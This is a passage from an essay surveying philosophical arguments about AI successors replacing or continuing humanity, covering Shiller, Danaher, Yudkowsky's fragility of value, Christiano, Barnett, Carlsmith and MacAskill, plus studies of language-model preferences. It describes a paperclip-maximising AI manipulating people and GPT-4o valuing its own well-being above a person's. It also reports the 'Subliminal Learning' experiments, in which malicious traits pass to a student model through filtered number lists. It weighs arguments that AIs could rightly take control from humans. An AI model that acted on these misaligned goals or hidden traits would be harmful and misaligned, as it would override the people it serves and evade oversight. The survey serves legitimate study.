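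He then considers whether we should preserve humans for the sake of diversity, as we preserve giant pandas. He answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than people do, and that humanity has badly damaged the diversity of nature. He adds that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just for variety. Finally, he says that keeping a token number of humans in small communities would fit the spirit of his proposal.

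Under that concession, humanity would branch rather than be replaced, since it would not be extinct if a few villages remained. This would also satisfy much of what Frick asks for, because his argument requires humanity to survive but not to be numerous. But Bernal's human zoo suggests a reason to worry about how the villagers' more powerful neighbours would treat them.

### The cost to people now alive

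Shiller's proposal depends on existing people having to sacrifice little, because the Future Beneficence Principle does not apply if the sacrifice is large. He rules out force and suicide. People would instead choose artificial children, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. He does not propose to stop anyone from having natural children. He claims only that stepping aside would be "the good and decent thing" to do, and leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

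If 99% of eight billion people accepted Shiller's advice, 80 million would not. If the couples who refused had three surviving children on average, and their descendants did the same, their population would grow by half each generation and pass eight billion in the twelfth. Voluntary extinction therefore requires practically everyone to agree and to keep agreeing. If governments prevented the remaining births, the people who wanted children would have to make a very great sacrifice, and Shiller's principle would no longer support the policy.

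Even if everyone did agree, Scheffler's infertility case suggests that the last generation might still find much of its life pointless. Shiller replies that its members need not feel lonely or despair, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. That may be true if they regard the machines as their heirs, but if they see them only as pleasant company, the harm could be enormous even though nobody is ill or poor.

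People who love humanity would also count its disappearance as a loss in itself. Shiller warns that attachment to our own species may be a bias like favouritism towards one's own race or sex. But an employer who rejects a woman because of her sex gives her grounds for complaint, whereas a machine that nobody ever builds does not exist to have any. Our attachment to humans would be a serious moral fault if it led us to mistreat existing artificial creatures. It is harder to see what is wrong with it as a reason for not creating them.

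The argument would also apply to the successors. If engineers in 2200 could design creatures with much better lives than those built in 2150, the earlier ones would have the same reason to step aside. Shiller could accept this, and each replacement might be an improvement. But some people will suspect that a principle requiring each population to give way whenever a better one could be made misses part of why we value one another.

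Shiller knows that many readers will treat his argument as a *reductio*, a proof that one of its assumptions must be false, and he asks them to say which one. The two most doubtful assumptions are that replacing humanity would do little harm to people now alive, and that if we should avoid harming future people, we should also give them the best lives possible.

### Artificial offspring and meaning in life

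John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, reaches a milder conclusion from Scheffler's premise. By artificial offspring he means beings that people construct, directly or through other machines, and that share much of our way of thinking and valuing but are less frail than we are. His model is Lal, the android daughter whom the android Data builds in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. He calls the continued existence of human-like beings after our deaths the collective afterlife, which has nothing supernatural about it. His argument is:

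1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support whatever gives our lives meaning and value.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to secure a collective afterlife of the kind that sustains meaning.
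5. So we have reason to pursue the creation of artificial offspring.

Scheffler wrote about the survival of human beings, but Danaher writes about the survival of "human-like beings", and the rest of his argument depends on that change. He points out that people in the infertility case grieve the absence of strangers as well as of their own descendants, so a genetic tie to the next generation can't be what matters. He infers that what matters is a similar outlook, with similar projects and a willingness to continue our arts and sciences.

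The infertility case doesn't quite show this, because the missing strangers are all human. It shows that we don't need our successors to be our relatives, but it doesn't settle whether we need them to be human.

Danaher also asks readers to imagine that the next generation will all be androids like Data, and that a catastrophe will destroy them thirty days after the reader's death. He expects readers to feel as much despair as in Scheffler's original asteroid case. He may be right, but the death of billions of likeable androids would be terrible whether or not they had given anybody's life meaning. Danaher notes that Scheffler's case has a similar problem. A better test would be to imagine that all humans are infertile, and to ask how much less dismayed readers would be if androids were going to inherit everything.

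Danaher gives several reasons why artificial offspring might be better than biological ones at sustaining meaning. They could pursue science and art without tiring, and be less prone to weakness of will. They would not need air or water and could live long enough to travel between stars, so they might outlast the Sun. No woman would have to bear the burdens of pregnancy to produce them, and designers might give them a warning system that worked without causing pain.

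Their durability also helps with a criticism of Scheffler by the philosopher Mark Johnston. Johnston says that if every generation needs a later one to give its life meaning, life resembles a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money and eventually runs out of investors. Danaher is not sure the criticism succeeds, since trouble in the very distant future need not make life pointless today. But he thinks it sensible to hedge by making the series of generations last as long as possible.

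Danaher argues for creating artificial offspring because the project would benefit people living now, not because the offspring would be happy. Shiller, by contrast, asks living people to give something up for the sake of future beings. Danaher says living people would benefit even if they never saw the offspring completed, as long as humanity was committed to the project and had a good chance of success.

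He does not recommend replacement either. Biological and artificial offspring could exist side by side, and he offers only one reason for creating the artificial kind, which other considerations might outweigh. Even so, his fourth premise needs the two kinds not to endanger each other. Suppose that humans alone have an 80% chance of lasting another thousand years, and that artificial offspring, if we try to create them, have an independent chance of 50%. The chance that at least one of them lasts is

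1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

If the attempt reduced the humans' own chance to 60%, it would be

1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8,

and the project would have gained nothing. Anyone who cared about humans in particular would be worse off.

Danaher's argument also requires the offspring to be tough enough to reach other stars while remaining enough like us to care about our projects. He sees the difficulty and says their abilities should be within or slightly beyond the normal human range. That might hold for the first generation, but the competition Hanson and Bostrom describe could change what their descendants care about.

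### Successors as insurance

In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça consider successors as a last resort if the Earth were becoming completely uninhabitable for carbon-based life. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), a reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, they explain that people would give an AI system as much human knowledge as possible and train it to behave as humans do at their best, without uploading anyone. Since people disagree about which human traits are best, machine learning might help to select them.

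In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) describes AI successors as an insurance policy against human extinction, but worries that this approach accepts extinction too quickly. The money and effort might do more good if spent on preventing the disaster. The policy also fails to cover one of the main risks, a hostile superintelligence that kills everyone, because it could stop the successors from taking over or use their computers for something else. A friendly AI strong enough to protect the successors from it could presumably have protected humanity too.

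Lavazza and Vilaça reply in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024) that people can work on preventing extinction and prepare successors at the same time, and that an AI designed to save humanity could go wrong just as one designed to succeed it could. They still regard extinction as the worst case. After a critic associated the proposal with "digital eugenics", Vilaça repeated in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026) that it does not recommend replacing humanity. The proposal is only that if extinction were imminent and irreversible, preserving some human value would be better than doing nothing.

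That is hard to dispute, but the preparations would have to start before anyone knew that extinction was unavoidable, when the money could still be spent on preventing it. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a disaster that kills all humans but not the successors, and that the successors would then have a 1% chance of producing a future as good as ours would have been. Preparing them would save an expected 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, of the future's value. Lowering the risk of the disaster from 5% to 4.9% would save about 0.1%. On these invented figures, preparing successors would be the better use of money only if it cost less than about half as much as lowering the risk, or if it cost the same and their chance of success were above about 2%. Having successors ready might also make people less careful, as insurance sometimes does.

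According to Lavazza and Vilaça's reply, Glannon objects that machine learning cannot guarantee successors much better than us, because they would still be based on human concepts. If they were entirely different from us, he adds, our moral concepts would not apply to them. Lavazza and Vilaça agree. They expect the successors to lack some of our selfishness and cognitive biases at first, but not to be infallible. They also want the successors to have enough freedom to cope with a changing environment, so nobody could predict what sort of society they would develop.

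### A world in which nobody feels anything

Shiller assumes that the successors will be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça do not, so their proposal raises the question of whether successors without any experience would be worth having. The machines imagined earlier, which perform Schubert but feel nothing, would be an example.

If pleasure is the only good, the lives of unconscious beings have no value for them. But on other theories a life can go well because of knowledge, achievement, friendship or the satisfaction of desires, and Erler points out that an unconscious being might be able to have some of these. He also considers the possibility that an unconscious machine could be psychologically continuous with a human being, if memories, beliefs and desires consist only in what they cause a system to do. Someone who held Parfit's view of survival might then expect to live on as a machine that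 felt nothing, and even to benefit from it.

Erler does not find this convincing. He asks who would want extra years of life as an unaware sleepwalker, even if those years brought encyclopaedic knowledge or great skill at the piano. A novelist might accept them to finish her last book, but Erler adds that it is hard to see what she would gain if neither she nor anyone else would ever consciously read it. The example suggests that knowledge and achievement are good for someone only if that person, or someone else who benefits from them, is conscious.

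An unconscious world could still have some value, even if it was not value for anyone. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore thought it better for a beautiful world to exist than an ugly one, even if no one would ever see either. He later doubted that anything could be good in itself without some feeling. Erler imagines a modern version, a world full of systems like AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, which keep advancing science and culture with no one to notice. He doubts that this world would have much value. Someone who shares Moore's earlier view, or who thinks that a great painting deserves to survive for its own sake, could say that it would have a little, though far less than most people hope for when they imagine that humanity will have worthy heirs.

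It is also hard to say which human practices such successors would continue. A machine could tell jokes and other machines could produce laughter, but nobody would find anything funny. Friendship without affection, or a concert that nobody hears, seems more like a re-enactment than a continuation. Mathematics would perhaps survive the change better, because a proof is valid whoever writes it.

Lavazza and Vilaça largely concede that an AI that blindly carried out its orders without consciousness would not preserve the value that human beings have. They defend unconscious successors as a means to something better. Such successors could witness what humans had done, and could work on making machines conscious or on repeating the natural processes that first produced conscious life. They also suggest hybrids of electronics and brain organoids (small pieces of living human brain tissue grown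 in a laboratory), which might have some chance of being conscious.

Calling the successors witnesses adds little to the case for them. If they experience nothing, they would only preserve a record of our history, and an archive could do that while being cheaper to build and less likely to go wrong. Bringing back conscious life is a much better reason, since a machine that survived on a dead planet and eventually filled it with happy creatures would have done something wonderful. But it would also be experimenting on beings that could suffer, with nobody to object if the experiments went badly. Its value as a successor would depend on how likely it was to succeed and what it did along the way.

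In practice, people might not know whether the successors were conscious. Danaher replies that nobody can directly observe a human child's experience either. We infer that other people are conscious because they behave as we do, and he thinks we should make the same inference about artificial offspring. He sees no more reason to worry that machines that behave like humans will lack consciousness than to worry that all future humans will.

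We have stronger evidence that children are conscious than we would have for machines. A child resembles her parents in her brain and origins as well as her behaviour, so if they are conscious, she almost certainly is too. A machine might talk about its feelings only because its builders trained it to speak as humans do. Lavazza and Vilaça cite an experiment in which ChatGPT-4's choices and personality scores resembled those of randomly chosen people, but this similarity does not show whether it felt anything. In a footnote, Shiller gives a better standard, which is to look for similar behaviour that results from similar cognitive processes. He also concedes that it is very reasonable to think we might never know whether we had created artificial minds.

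Suppose that a human future is worth 100, a future of conscious successors is worth 150, and a future of unconscious ones is worth nothing. Replacing humanity has the higher expected value only if the successors are more than two-thirds likely to be conscious. As long as both populations can live side by side, people could wait for better evidence before deciding.

### How people judge extinction

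Many of these arguments depend on what people would find dreadful or comforting, and psychologists have some evidence on this. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They then tested a slightly adapted version of a thought experiment by Parfit, which compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order from best to worst.

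The researchers asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Someone who thinks mainly of the victims will choose the first, because it involves four times as many deaths. Parfit chose the second, since only extinction removes the whole human future. Schubert and colleagues describe people who agree with him as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

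The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question. Besides the ordinary version, there was one about the death of zebras and one in which the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. Another reminded participants of the long-term consequences, and a utopian version said that humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long future better than the present in every way. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans and, using only the ordinary and utopian versions, with 196 Oxford students. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

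| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become infertile | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Utopian future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Without prompting, most people did not find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to people focusing on the victims and neglecting the long term. The results for zebras and for the reminder about the long term support this explanation. The infertility result also supports it in Britain, but among Americans the difference from the ordinary version was not statistically significant. The utopian version had the largest effect, so people seem to care how good the lost future would have been.

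The study by Schubert and colleagues cannot show how people would judge replacement, because none of its outcomes included successors. Most participants probably pictured an empty planet, and the utopian version even stated that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which successors might preserve. Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears permanently, from final extinction, in which we also leave no successors. The study did not separate the two, so someone who found extinction uniquely bad might have objected to the loss of *Homo sapiens* or to the loss of a happy future that machines could also enjoy.

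Researchers could separate these reactions by keeping the last humans' lives the same and varying what follows them. Some participants would read that nobody follows, others that conscious machines with human interests do, and others that machines without feelings do. The infertile version would be the best one to start with because it is closest to the peaceful extinction Shiller has in mind.

In more recent surveys, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 69% of an American sample and 70% of a Chinese one thought extinction within the next century would be bad, while 7% and 9% thought it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. Successors who carried on our science might reassure people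 concerned mainly about progress, but people who felt a duty to future generations would first have to decide whether machines could count as a future generation.

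## How much of human value an AI successor would keep, from 2018

Many people who could accept AI successors would want them to care about something worthwhile. Much of the debate since 2018 responds to an older claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that leaving one element out of an AI's values could make its whole future worthless.

### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless its goals inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He would be delighted by an unfamiliar future of strange beings with pleasures he could never understand, but he thinks such beings will exist only if somebody's values lead to their creation.

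He illustrates this by removing one value at a time. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find one superb experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feelings people enjoy, but did not care what the feelings were about, would feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without having done either. A mind that cared about everything except experience might make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed.

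A very intelligent mind might not correct a mistake in its goals, as Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) explains. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). The standard example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand why people love their children and use that knowledge to manipulate them into making paperclips. It would have no reason to change its goal, because a version of itself with kinder goals would make fewer paperclips.

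Yudkowsky says something similar about boredom. Any good learner explores for a while, since it might find something better than what it has. But most possible minds would then settle on the best option they had found and repeat it. Humans also want novelty for its own sake, which he considers a peculiarity of our evolution.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't imply that anyone is likely to build a paperclip maximiser. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky also needs to show that realistic ways of making AI would leave out something essential. He says this is very probable, but refers readers to his earlier writing for most of the argument.

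### Multiplying and averaging

How much a missing value matters depends on how values combine. Suppose that a good future has ten components, such as happiness, friendship and knowledge, and that an AI successor achieves each of them to 80% of the possible extent. If the value of the future is the average of the components, it keeps 80% of what it could have had. If the components multiply, it keeps

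0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

or about 11%.

| How far the successor achieves the ten components | Value kept if they average | Value kept if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| All at 99% | 99% | 90% |
| All at 93% | 93% | 48% |
| All at 80% | 80% | 11% |
| Nine at 100%, one absent | 90% | 0% |

Some components of value plainly multiply. Total happiness is the number of people times their average happiness, so if either is zero, the total is too. Other components seem closer to adding. A world without music would be poorer, but its hospitals would still be worth having. Yudkowsky's most persuasive case is the one without conscious experience, because on many views nothing else is worth much if nobody is conscious. His case of an endlessly repeated experience is less clear, because someone who thinks pleasure is the only good would not mind the repetition.

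*On the fragility of values* raises a further doubt. Suppose that an AI has a complete and accurate version of human values and an irrelevant desire for paperclips, and tries to maximise the sum of the two. The result could still be good, as long as looking after people means giving up few paperclips. So adding something foolish to an AI's values may do much less harm than leaving out something important. But this is reassuring only if the AI already has a complete version of human values, and Yudkowsky expects the attempt to give it one to go wrong.

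### Sympathy for an AI and trust in it

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano asks whether an unaligned AI could still be a good successor. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An AI could therefore have excellent values without being aligned, or be aligned with a terrible operator.

Christiano distinguishes an AI that deserves our sympathy from one whose goals we should be glad to see it achieve. This is the earlier distinction between moral status and value, and he worries that compassionate people will overlook it. Companies will be able to make AI systems as appealing as possible, so a system might win everyone's sympathy before anyone had asked what it would do with power, and doubters could look like moral monsters.

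People who are relaxed about AI successors often think of them as children. Christiano suggests that thinking of them as corporations is just as realistic. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising its profits, or whatever profit has become by then. He considers both comparisons too crude to settle the matter.

Christiano defined a good successor as an AI for which handing over control of the world would be better than taking a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned future is worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing, the successor's future has to be worth more than 90. He was very unsure how many AIs would meet this high standard. He guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align it, but said that further thought could reduce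 this estimate to zero or raise it above 90%.

His main example of a good unaligned successor is deliberately outlandish:

1. People simulate a planet like Earth and wait for evolution to produce a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours.
2. They test whether its members are the kind of people who would themselves hand over their world to a simulated civilisation, if the alternative was a serious risk of extinction.
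3. If they are, people tell them the truth and give them control.

If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, since each would give up its own and get a new one through an alien simulation. Christiano thinks this would be much better for everyone than accepting a 10% risk of extinction. The test keeps ruthless civilisations from gaining worlds without giving any up. Christiano adds that we can't be sure we aren't the simulated ones, in which case someone might be testing our own generosity.

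He calls the plan "completely insane". Its obvious weakness is that a civilisation only has to behave well while it is powerless to pass the test, and predicting what it would do with a whole universe might be as difficult as aligning an AI. The example does make it plausible that beings produced by something like our own history could be worthy successors without anyone having given them human values. But companies don't make AI by evolving societies of parents, friends and neighbours, so the example gives us little reason to expect the same of the systems they do make.

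Christiano would still much prefer an aligned AI, because people who keep control can think for longer and hand over the universe later if that seems right. He regards a good unaligned successor as a fallback in case alignment proves too hard.

### Would humans do any better?

Keeping our options open is valuable only if we would choose well among them. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, doubts that we would. By "unaligned" he means that an AI does not share human preferences. He considers the question mainly from the viewpoint of total utilitarianism, which says that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, no matter whose it is. His argument runs roughly as follows:

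1. If an AI has welfare, it counts as much as the same amount of human welfare.
2. Unaligned AIs are about as likely to be conscious as aligned ones. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, so it is probably not a rare accident, and many theories explain it by kinds of information processing that both sorts of AI would share.
3. A conscious being can get real satisfaction from an odd goal. A man may be delighted with a luxury watch, and an AI might be delighted with a paperclip.
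4. Few humans try to fill the world with happy beings. They mostly spend money on themselves and their families, and when they create other conscious creatures in large numbers, it is usually to eat them.
5. AIs that learn from human writing will probably absorb many human ideas about what matters, even if their preferences differ from ours.
6. So there is no strong reason to expect more total welfare from a future under human control than from one under unaligned AIs.

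Barnett's conclusion is tentative, and he says aligning AI could turn out to be good or bad by this standard. He supports alignment instead because it would protect people alive now. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he also says he would be happy to give unaligned AIs some control of the future, as he would human children.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, replies that Barnett focuses on the wrong source of value. Welfare that arises as a by-product of economic activity may be tiny compared with what someone could create on purpose. If a civilisation spends 99% of its resources on ordinary consumption and 1% on creating the best lives it can, and each unit of the 1% produces a thousand times as much welfare, the 1% accounts for about 91% of the total. In that case, the average person's selfishness hardly matters compared with whether humans or AIs would include more of the unusual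 individuals who try to do good on a vast scale. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to move towards values like his, but is less confident that AIs would, because their training may give them complicated and slightly distorted goals.

Barnett answers that an AI adds as much to the total by making itself intensely happy as by making someone else equally happy. Greenblatt agrees that motives don't affect the value of an experience, but he thinks selfish beings would have little reason to create more beings, so far fewer would exist to be happy.

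The researcher Rohin Shah offers a simple model in the discussion of Barnett's essay. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, of which humans hold a thousand, including Shah's own. An aligned AI that weighted human values equally would give Shah's a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI that drew its values at random from the million would give Shah's an expected weight of 1/1,000,000, so by his standards the aligned AI would be a thousand times better.

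In this model, an unaligned AI's values are random, while Barnett expects them to resemble human ones. If there were even a 10% chance that the AI picked up the same thousand values as humans, the expected weight on Shah's values would rise to about 1/10,000, and the aligned AI would be only ten times better. So the disagreement is largely about how many of our values an AI would adopt from our writing. It could learn a great deal about them without adopting any.

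Barnett also asks why Shah should trust future humans. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian five hundred years ago, so perhaps hardly anyone will be one in another five hundred. Shah worries about this somewhat, but expects future people to be closer to him than an AI would be because they will share more of his background. That seems right for the next few generations, but less convincing for people in the distant future, who might have redesigned their own minds.

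### Steering the future and sharing it

If small differences in values are so dangerous, it is unclear why we should fear only machines. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, addresses this problem in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). The series is about how agents with different values should treat one another and when it is right to seek or share power.

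Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's attitude "deep atheism", which *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* explains as a fundamental mistrust of both nature and intelligence. If neither can be relied on to produce anything good, it is tempting to try to control the whole future ourselves. On this account, that is the same ambition Yudkowsky fears an AI will have.

The fragility argument does not depend on species, so it also applies between humans. A monk might want every galaxy to be a place of silent contemplation, while his sister wants every galaxy to be a party. On Earth they get on well, and their values overlap a great deal. But if either could remake the universe without compromise, the other might find almost nothing in it worth having. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument therefore has to explain why a future controlled by other humans would be much safer than one controlled by AI.

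This may be partly because the monk and his sister don't have to choose a single future. They can divide the galaxies, visit each other and agree not to interfere. Carlsmith thinks such habits of niceness, cooperation and respect for boundaries are an important part of human ethics, and that people who worry about AI should not give them up. If a peaceful AI owns an asteroid and is slowly turning it into paperclips, our thinking the paperclips worthless does not by itself entitle us to take the asteroid.

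Hanson has complained that people who fear AI treat it as an alien "other" and want too much control over the values of future generations. Carlsmith finds much of this unconvincing, because someone can object to being killed without any prejudice against the killer. He gives the example of Timothy Treadwell, who loved the grizzly bears of Alaska and lived among them, and was eaten by one. Treadwell was right that the bears deserved gentleness, but he overestimated his own safety. Similarly, we could owe kindness to an AI with values very different from ours and still take great care not to put ourselves in its power.

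Carlsmith does not conclude that people should stop trying to influence the future. Before an AI exists, its makers have to give it some values, and choosing kind ones overrides nobody's wishes. Once it exists and has wishes of its own, changing it by force is harder to justify, at least if it has moral status. This is a strong reason to choose its values well at the start.

### How narrow the target is

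*Better Futures* (2025), an essay series by the moral philosopher William MacAskill, applies a similar argument to futures that humans control. In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the central essays, he and Fin Moorhouse use "eutopia" to mean a future nearly as good as any we could achieve. They conclude that eutopia is probably a very narrow target, according to James Brobin's summary of the series (2026).

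MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of the future as a product of many factors, each between 0 and 1. A society could be rich, free and happy and still lose most of the possible value through one large mistake, such as mistreating the digital minds that do its work or leaving nearly all of space empty when it could have filled it with good lives. Past societies often accepted practices that now seem appalling, and we may be doing the same.

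How narrow the target is depends on what is good. If value is proportional to the resources people use well, a civilisation that makes excellent use of 1% of the galaxies it could reach gets only 1% of the possible value. If value levels off, one galaxy used well might be almost as good as a billion, though terrible things happening elsewhere might still spoil the result.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) uses population ethics to show how much can depend on one question. On a total view, every life with positive welfare makes the world better. On a critical-level view, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds a critical level set above zero. Suppose that level is 10, and the same resources could support either 100 trillion minds with a welfare of 1 each or 20 billion with a welfare of 50 each. The total view favors the larger population,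 because its total welfare is 100 times as high. The critical-level view favors the smaller one, because every life in the larger population falls below the critical level.

| Population | Value on the total view | Value on the critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion minds at 1 | 100 trillion | −900 trillion |
| 20 billion minds at 50 | 1 trillion | 0.8 trillion |

Under the total view, choosing the smaller population loses 99% of the possible value, but under the critical-level view, the larger population is a disaster. Philosophers have not settled which view is right, and a successor that acted on the wrong one would lose nearly everything by the standards of the correct one.

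These arguments affect the case for keeping humans in charge. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of keeping control and would then achieve 10% of the value of the best possible future, and that all value is lost otherwise. The expected value is 8% of the best. Raising the chance of keeping control to 90% would increase it to 9%, whereas raising the quality of the human future to 20% would increase it to 16%. If human futures are usually that poor, an AI successor has a low standard to beat. But only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and these arguments don't show that an AI would be more likely than humans to reach one.

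The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one that spreads suffering to other planets, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never be negative. And a small fraction of the best possible future can still be a large amount of good. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one contributor warns that a future worth one part in 100,000 of the best need not be barren. Even our own world with all its pain removed might score very low on that scale, yet most people would be overjoyed to live in it. Yudkowsky's claim is much bleaker than MacAskill's, because he thinks a future without our values would contain almost nothing good, even by modest standards.

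### Whether intelligent beings would agree about morality

Fragility would matter much less if intelligent beings tended to discover what was right and then do it, because successors could work out whatever their makers had left out. This requires that there are moral truths, that good enough reasoning can find them, and that those who find them will act on them. Someone can accept the first two conditions and doubt the third, since people often do what they believe to be wrong. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, a mind could know every moral truth and still pursue an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips.

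In another essay in the series, *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people will come to aim at the good, and whether bargaining could make up for it if they don't. Groups with different values could trade. For example, those who care mainly about life on Earth might give up distant galaxies to people who want to fill them with happy minds. But a group could also threaten to create something that others hate, and a future in which such threats are common might be worse than one without bargaining.

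Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, doesn't expect AIs to become moral by themselves and proposes building some to be moral. Under the proposal, people would give these AIs control only after getting strong evidence that they are not scheming, are good at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and have already done well with less important decisions. The AIs would then pursue whatever is objectively best. If nothing is objectively best, they would follow a compromise between the views that humans would reach after careful thought, with each view weighted by its number of supporters. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on such a compromise would be worth less than a tenth of the best possible one, and that a world with no moral guidance would be worth less than a tenth of that.

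It would be hard to tell when an AI was ready. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether it was better at philosophy than the best humans. They could check whether its arguments were clear and valid. But they disagree among themselves about population ethics, so they would struggle to grade its answers on the questions where a mistake would matter most.

Shang Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that an AI would have its own ethics, rather than rules engineers had given it, only if it derived its own principles, intended to act on them, and revised them when they proved inconsistent. In Lu's view, present language models don't do this. Lu compares such an AI to AlphaGo, the program that found Go strategies that experts then studied and adopted. But experts could trust AlphaGo's strange moves because it kept winning, and ethics has no score to show whether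 a strange moral principle is a discovery or a mistake.

Even a successor that found the moral truth might be bad for us. If total utilitarianism is true and digital minds can produce far more happiness per unit of energy than human bodies can, a perfectly moral AI might conclude, as Shiller did, that humans should make way for digital minds. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Jean-Paul Van Belle (2026) lists principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold. He has high confidence in one that would lead it to put its own needs above those of less sentient beings such as us, and equal confidence in another that would lead it to treat us roughly as it hoped its own successors would treat it. These two principles could lead to opposite results, and he admits that he has no empirical evidence for any on his list.

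Bentham's Bulldog replies that humans could keep the solar system while the AIs used the rest of the universe. This would take very little from the AIs and give most people nearly everything they want. But an AI convinced that our resources could support trillions of happier beings might see leaving us even the solar system as a shameful waste, so we would need some reason to believe that it valued keeping its promises.

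The blogger also replies that if something really is best, we have reason to want it whether or not it suits us, since we would want it if we thought clearly enough. That may be true of many of our mistakes, but it is harder to accept if the conclusion is that our children should have no future. A mother might admit that she couldn't refute the argument and still refuse to act on it, and on Williams's view, discussed earlier, she would have fully understood her situation. She might also be morally right. If people have rights that no amount of happiness for others can override, an AI that discovered this would leave us alone.

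### Testing the preferences of language models

Barnett expects AIs to learn values something like ours from our writing, but Greenblatt expects those values to be distorted. Researchers have begun to test what current AI systems prefer.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They used a set of 500 outcomes described in words, and repeated each question with the options in both orders. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average utility *μₓ* and a variance *σₓ²*, and the probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

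Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ²* + *σᵧ²*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if *x* has an average utility of 1.2 and *y* of 0.2, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If its answers were random or went round in circles, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, no set of utilities would fit them well.

The utilities fitted better in more capable models, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of the preferences tested were circular. The content of the preferences was less reassuring. The choices of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, implied two preferences that its developers presumably never intended: it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

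Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar preferences. This may not be evidence of moral convergence, because the models had learned from much the same text with similar methods and could have picked up the same mistakes. Valuing a life in Japan ten times as much as one in the United States is probably such a mistake.

These results may reveal less about a model's values than they seem to. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that language models' preferences can change with the format of the question. When they repeated a comparison of lives from different countries and allowed GPT-4o to be neutral, its apparent favouritism largely disappeared. A person who had to answer thousands of questions about whom to let die might also show a pattern that she would be horrified to see called her values.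 In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog still held that AIs lack consistent and stable preferences over time, but offered no experiment. That view is compatible with the findings of Mazeika and colleagues, since a model could answer one kind of question consistently and behave quite differently in a long conversation or while carrying out a task.

### How traits pass from one model to another

A successor's values depend on what each generation of AI passes to the next, as well as on what the first generation learns from people. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found an unexpected way for this to happen in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their main experiment had four steps:

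1. They instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls.
2. They had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They trained a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the lists.
4. They asked the student in various ways to name its favourite animal.

The student chose the owl about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although it had seen nothing about owls. The lists apparently contained slight statistical traces of the teacher's preference.

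Cloud and colleagues then used a teacher that earlier training had made malicious. They again filtered its lists and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while students trained on ordinary teachers' lists did so less than 1% of the time.

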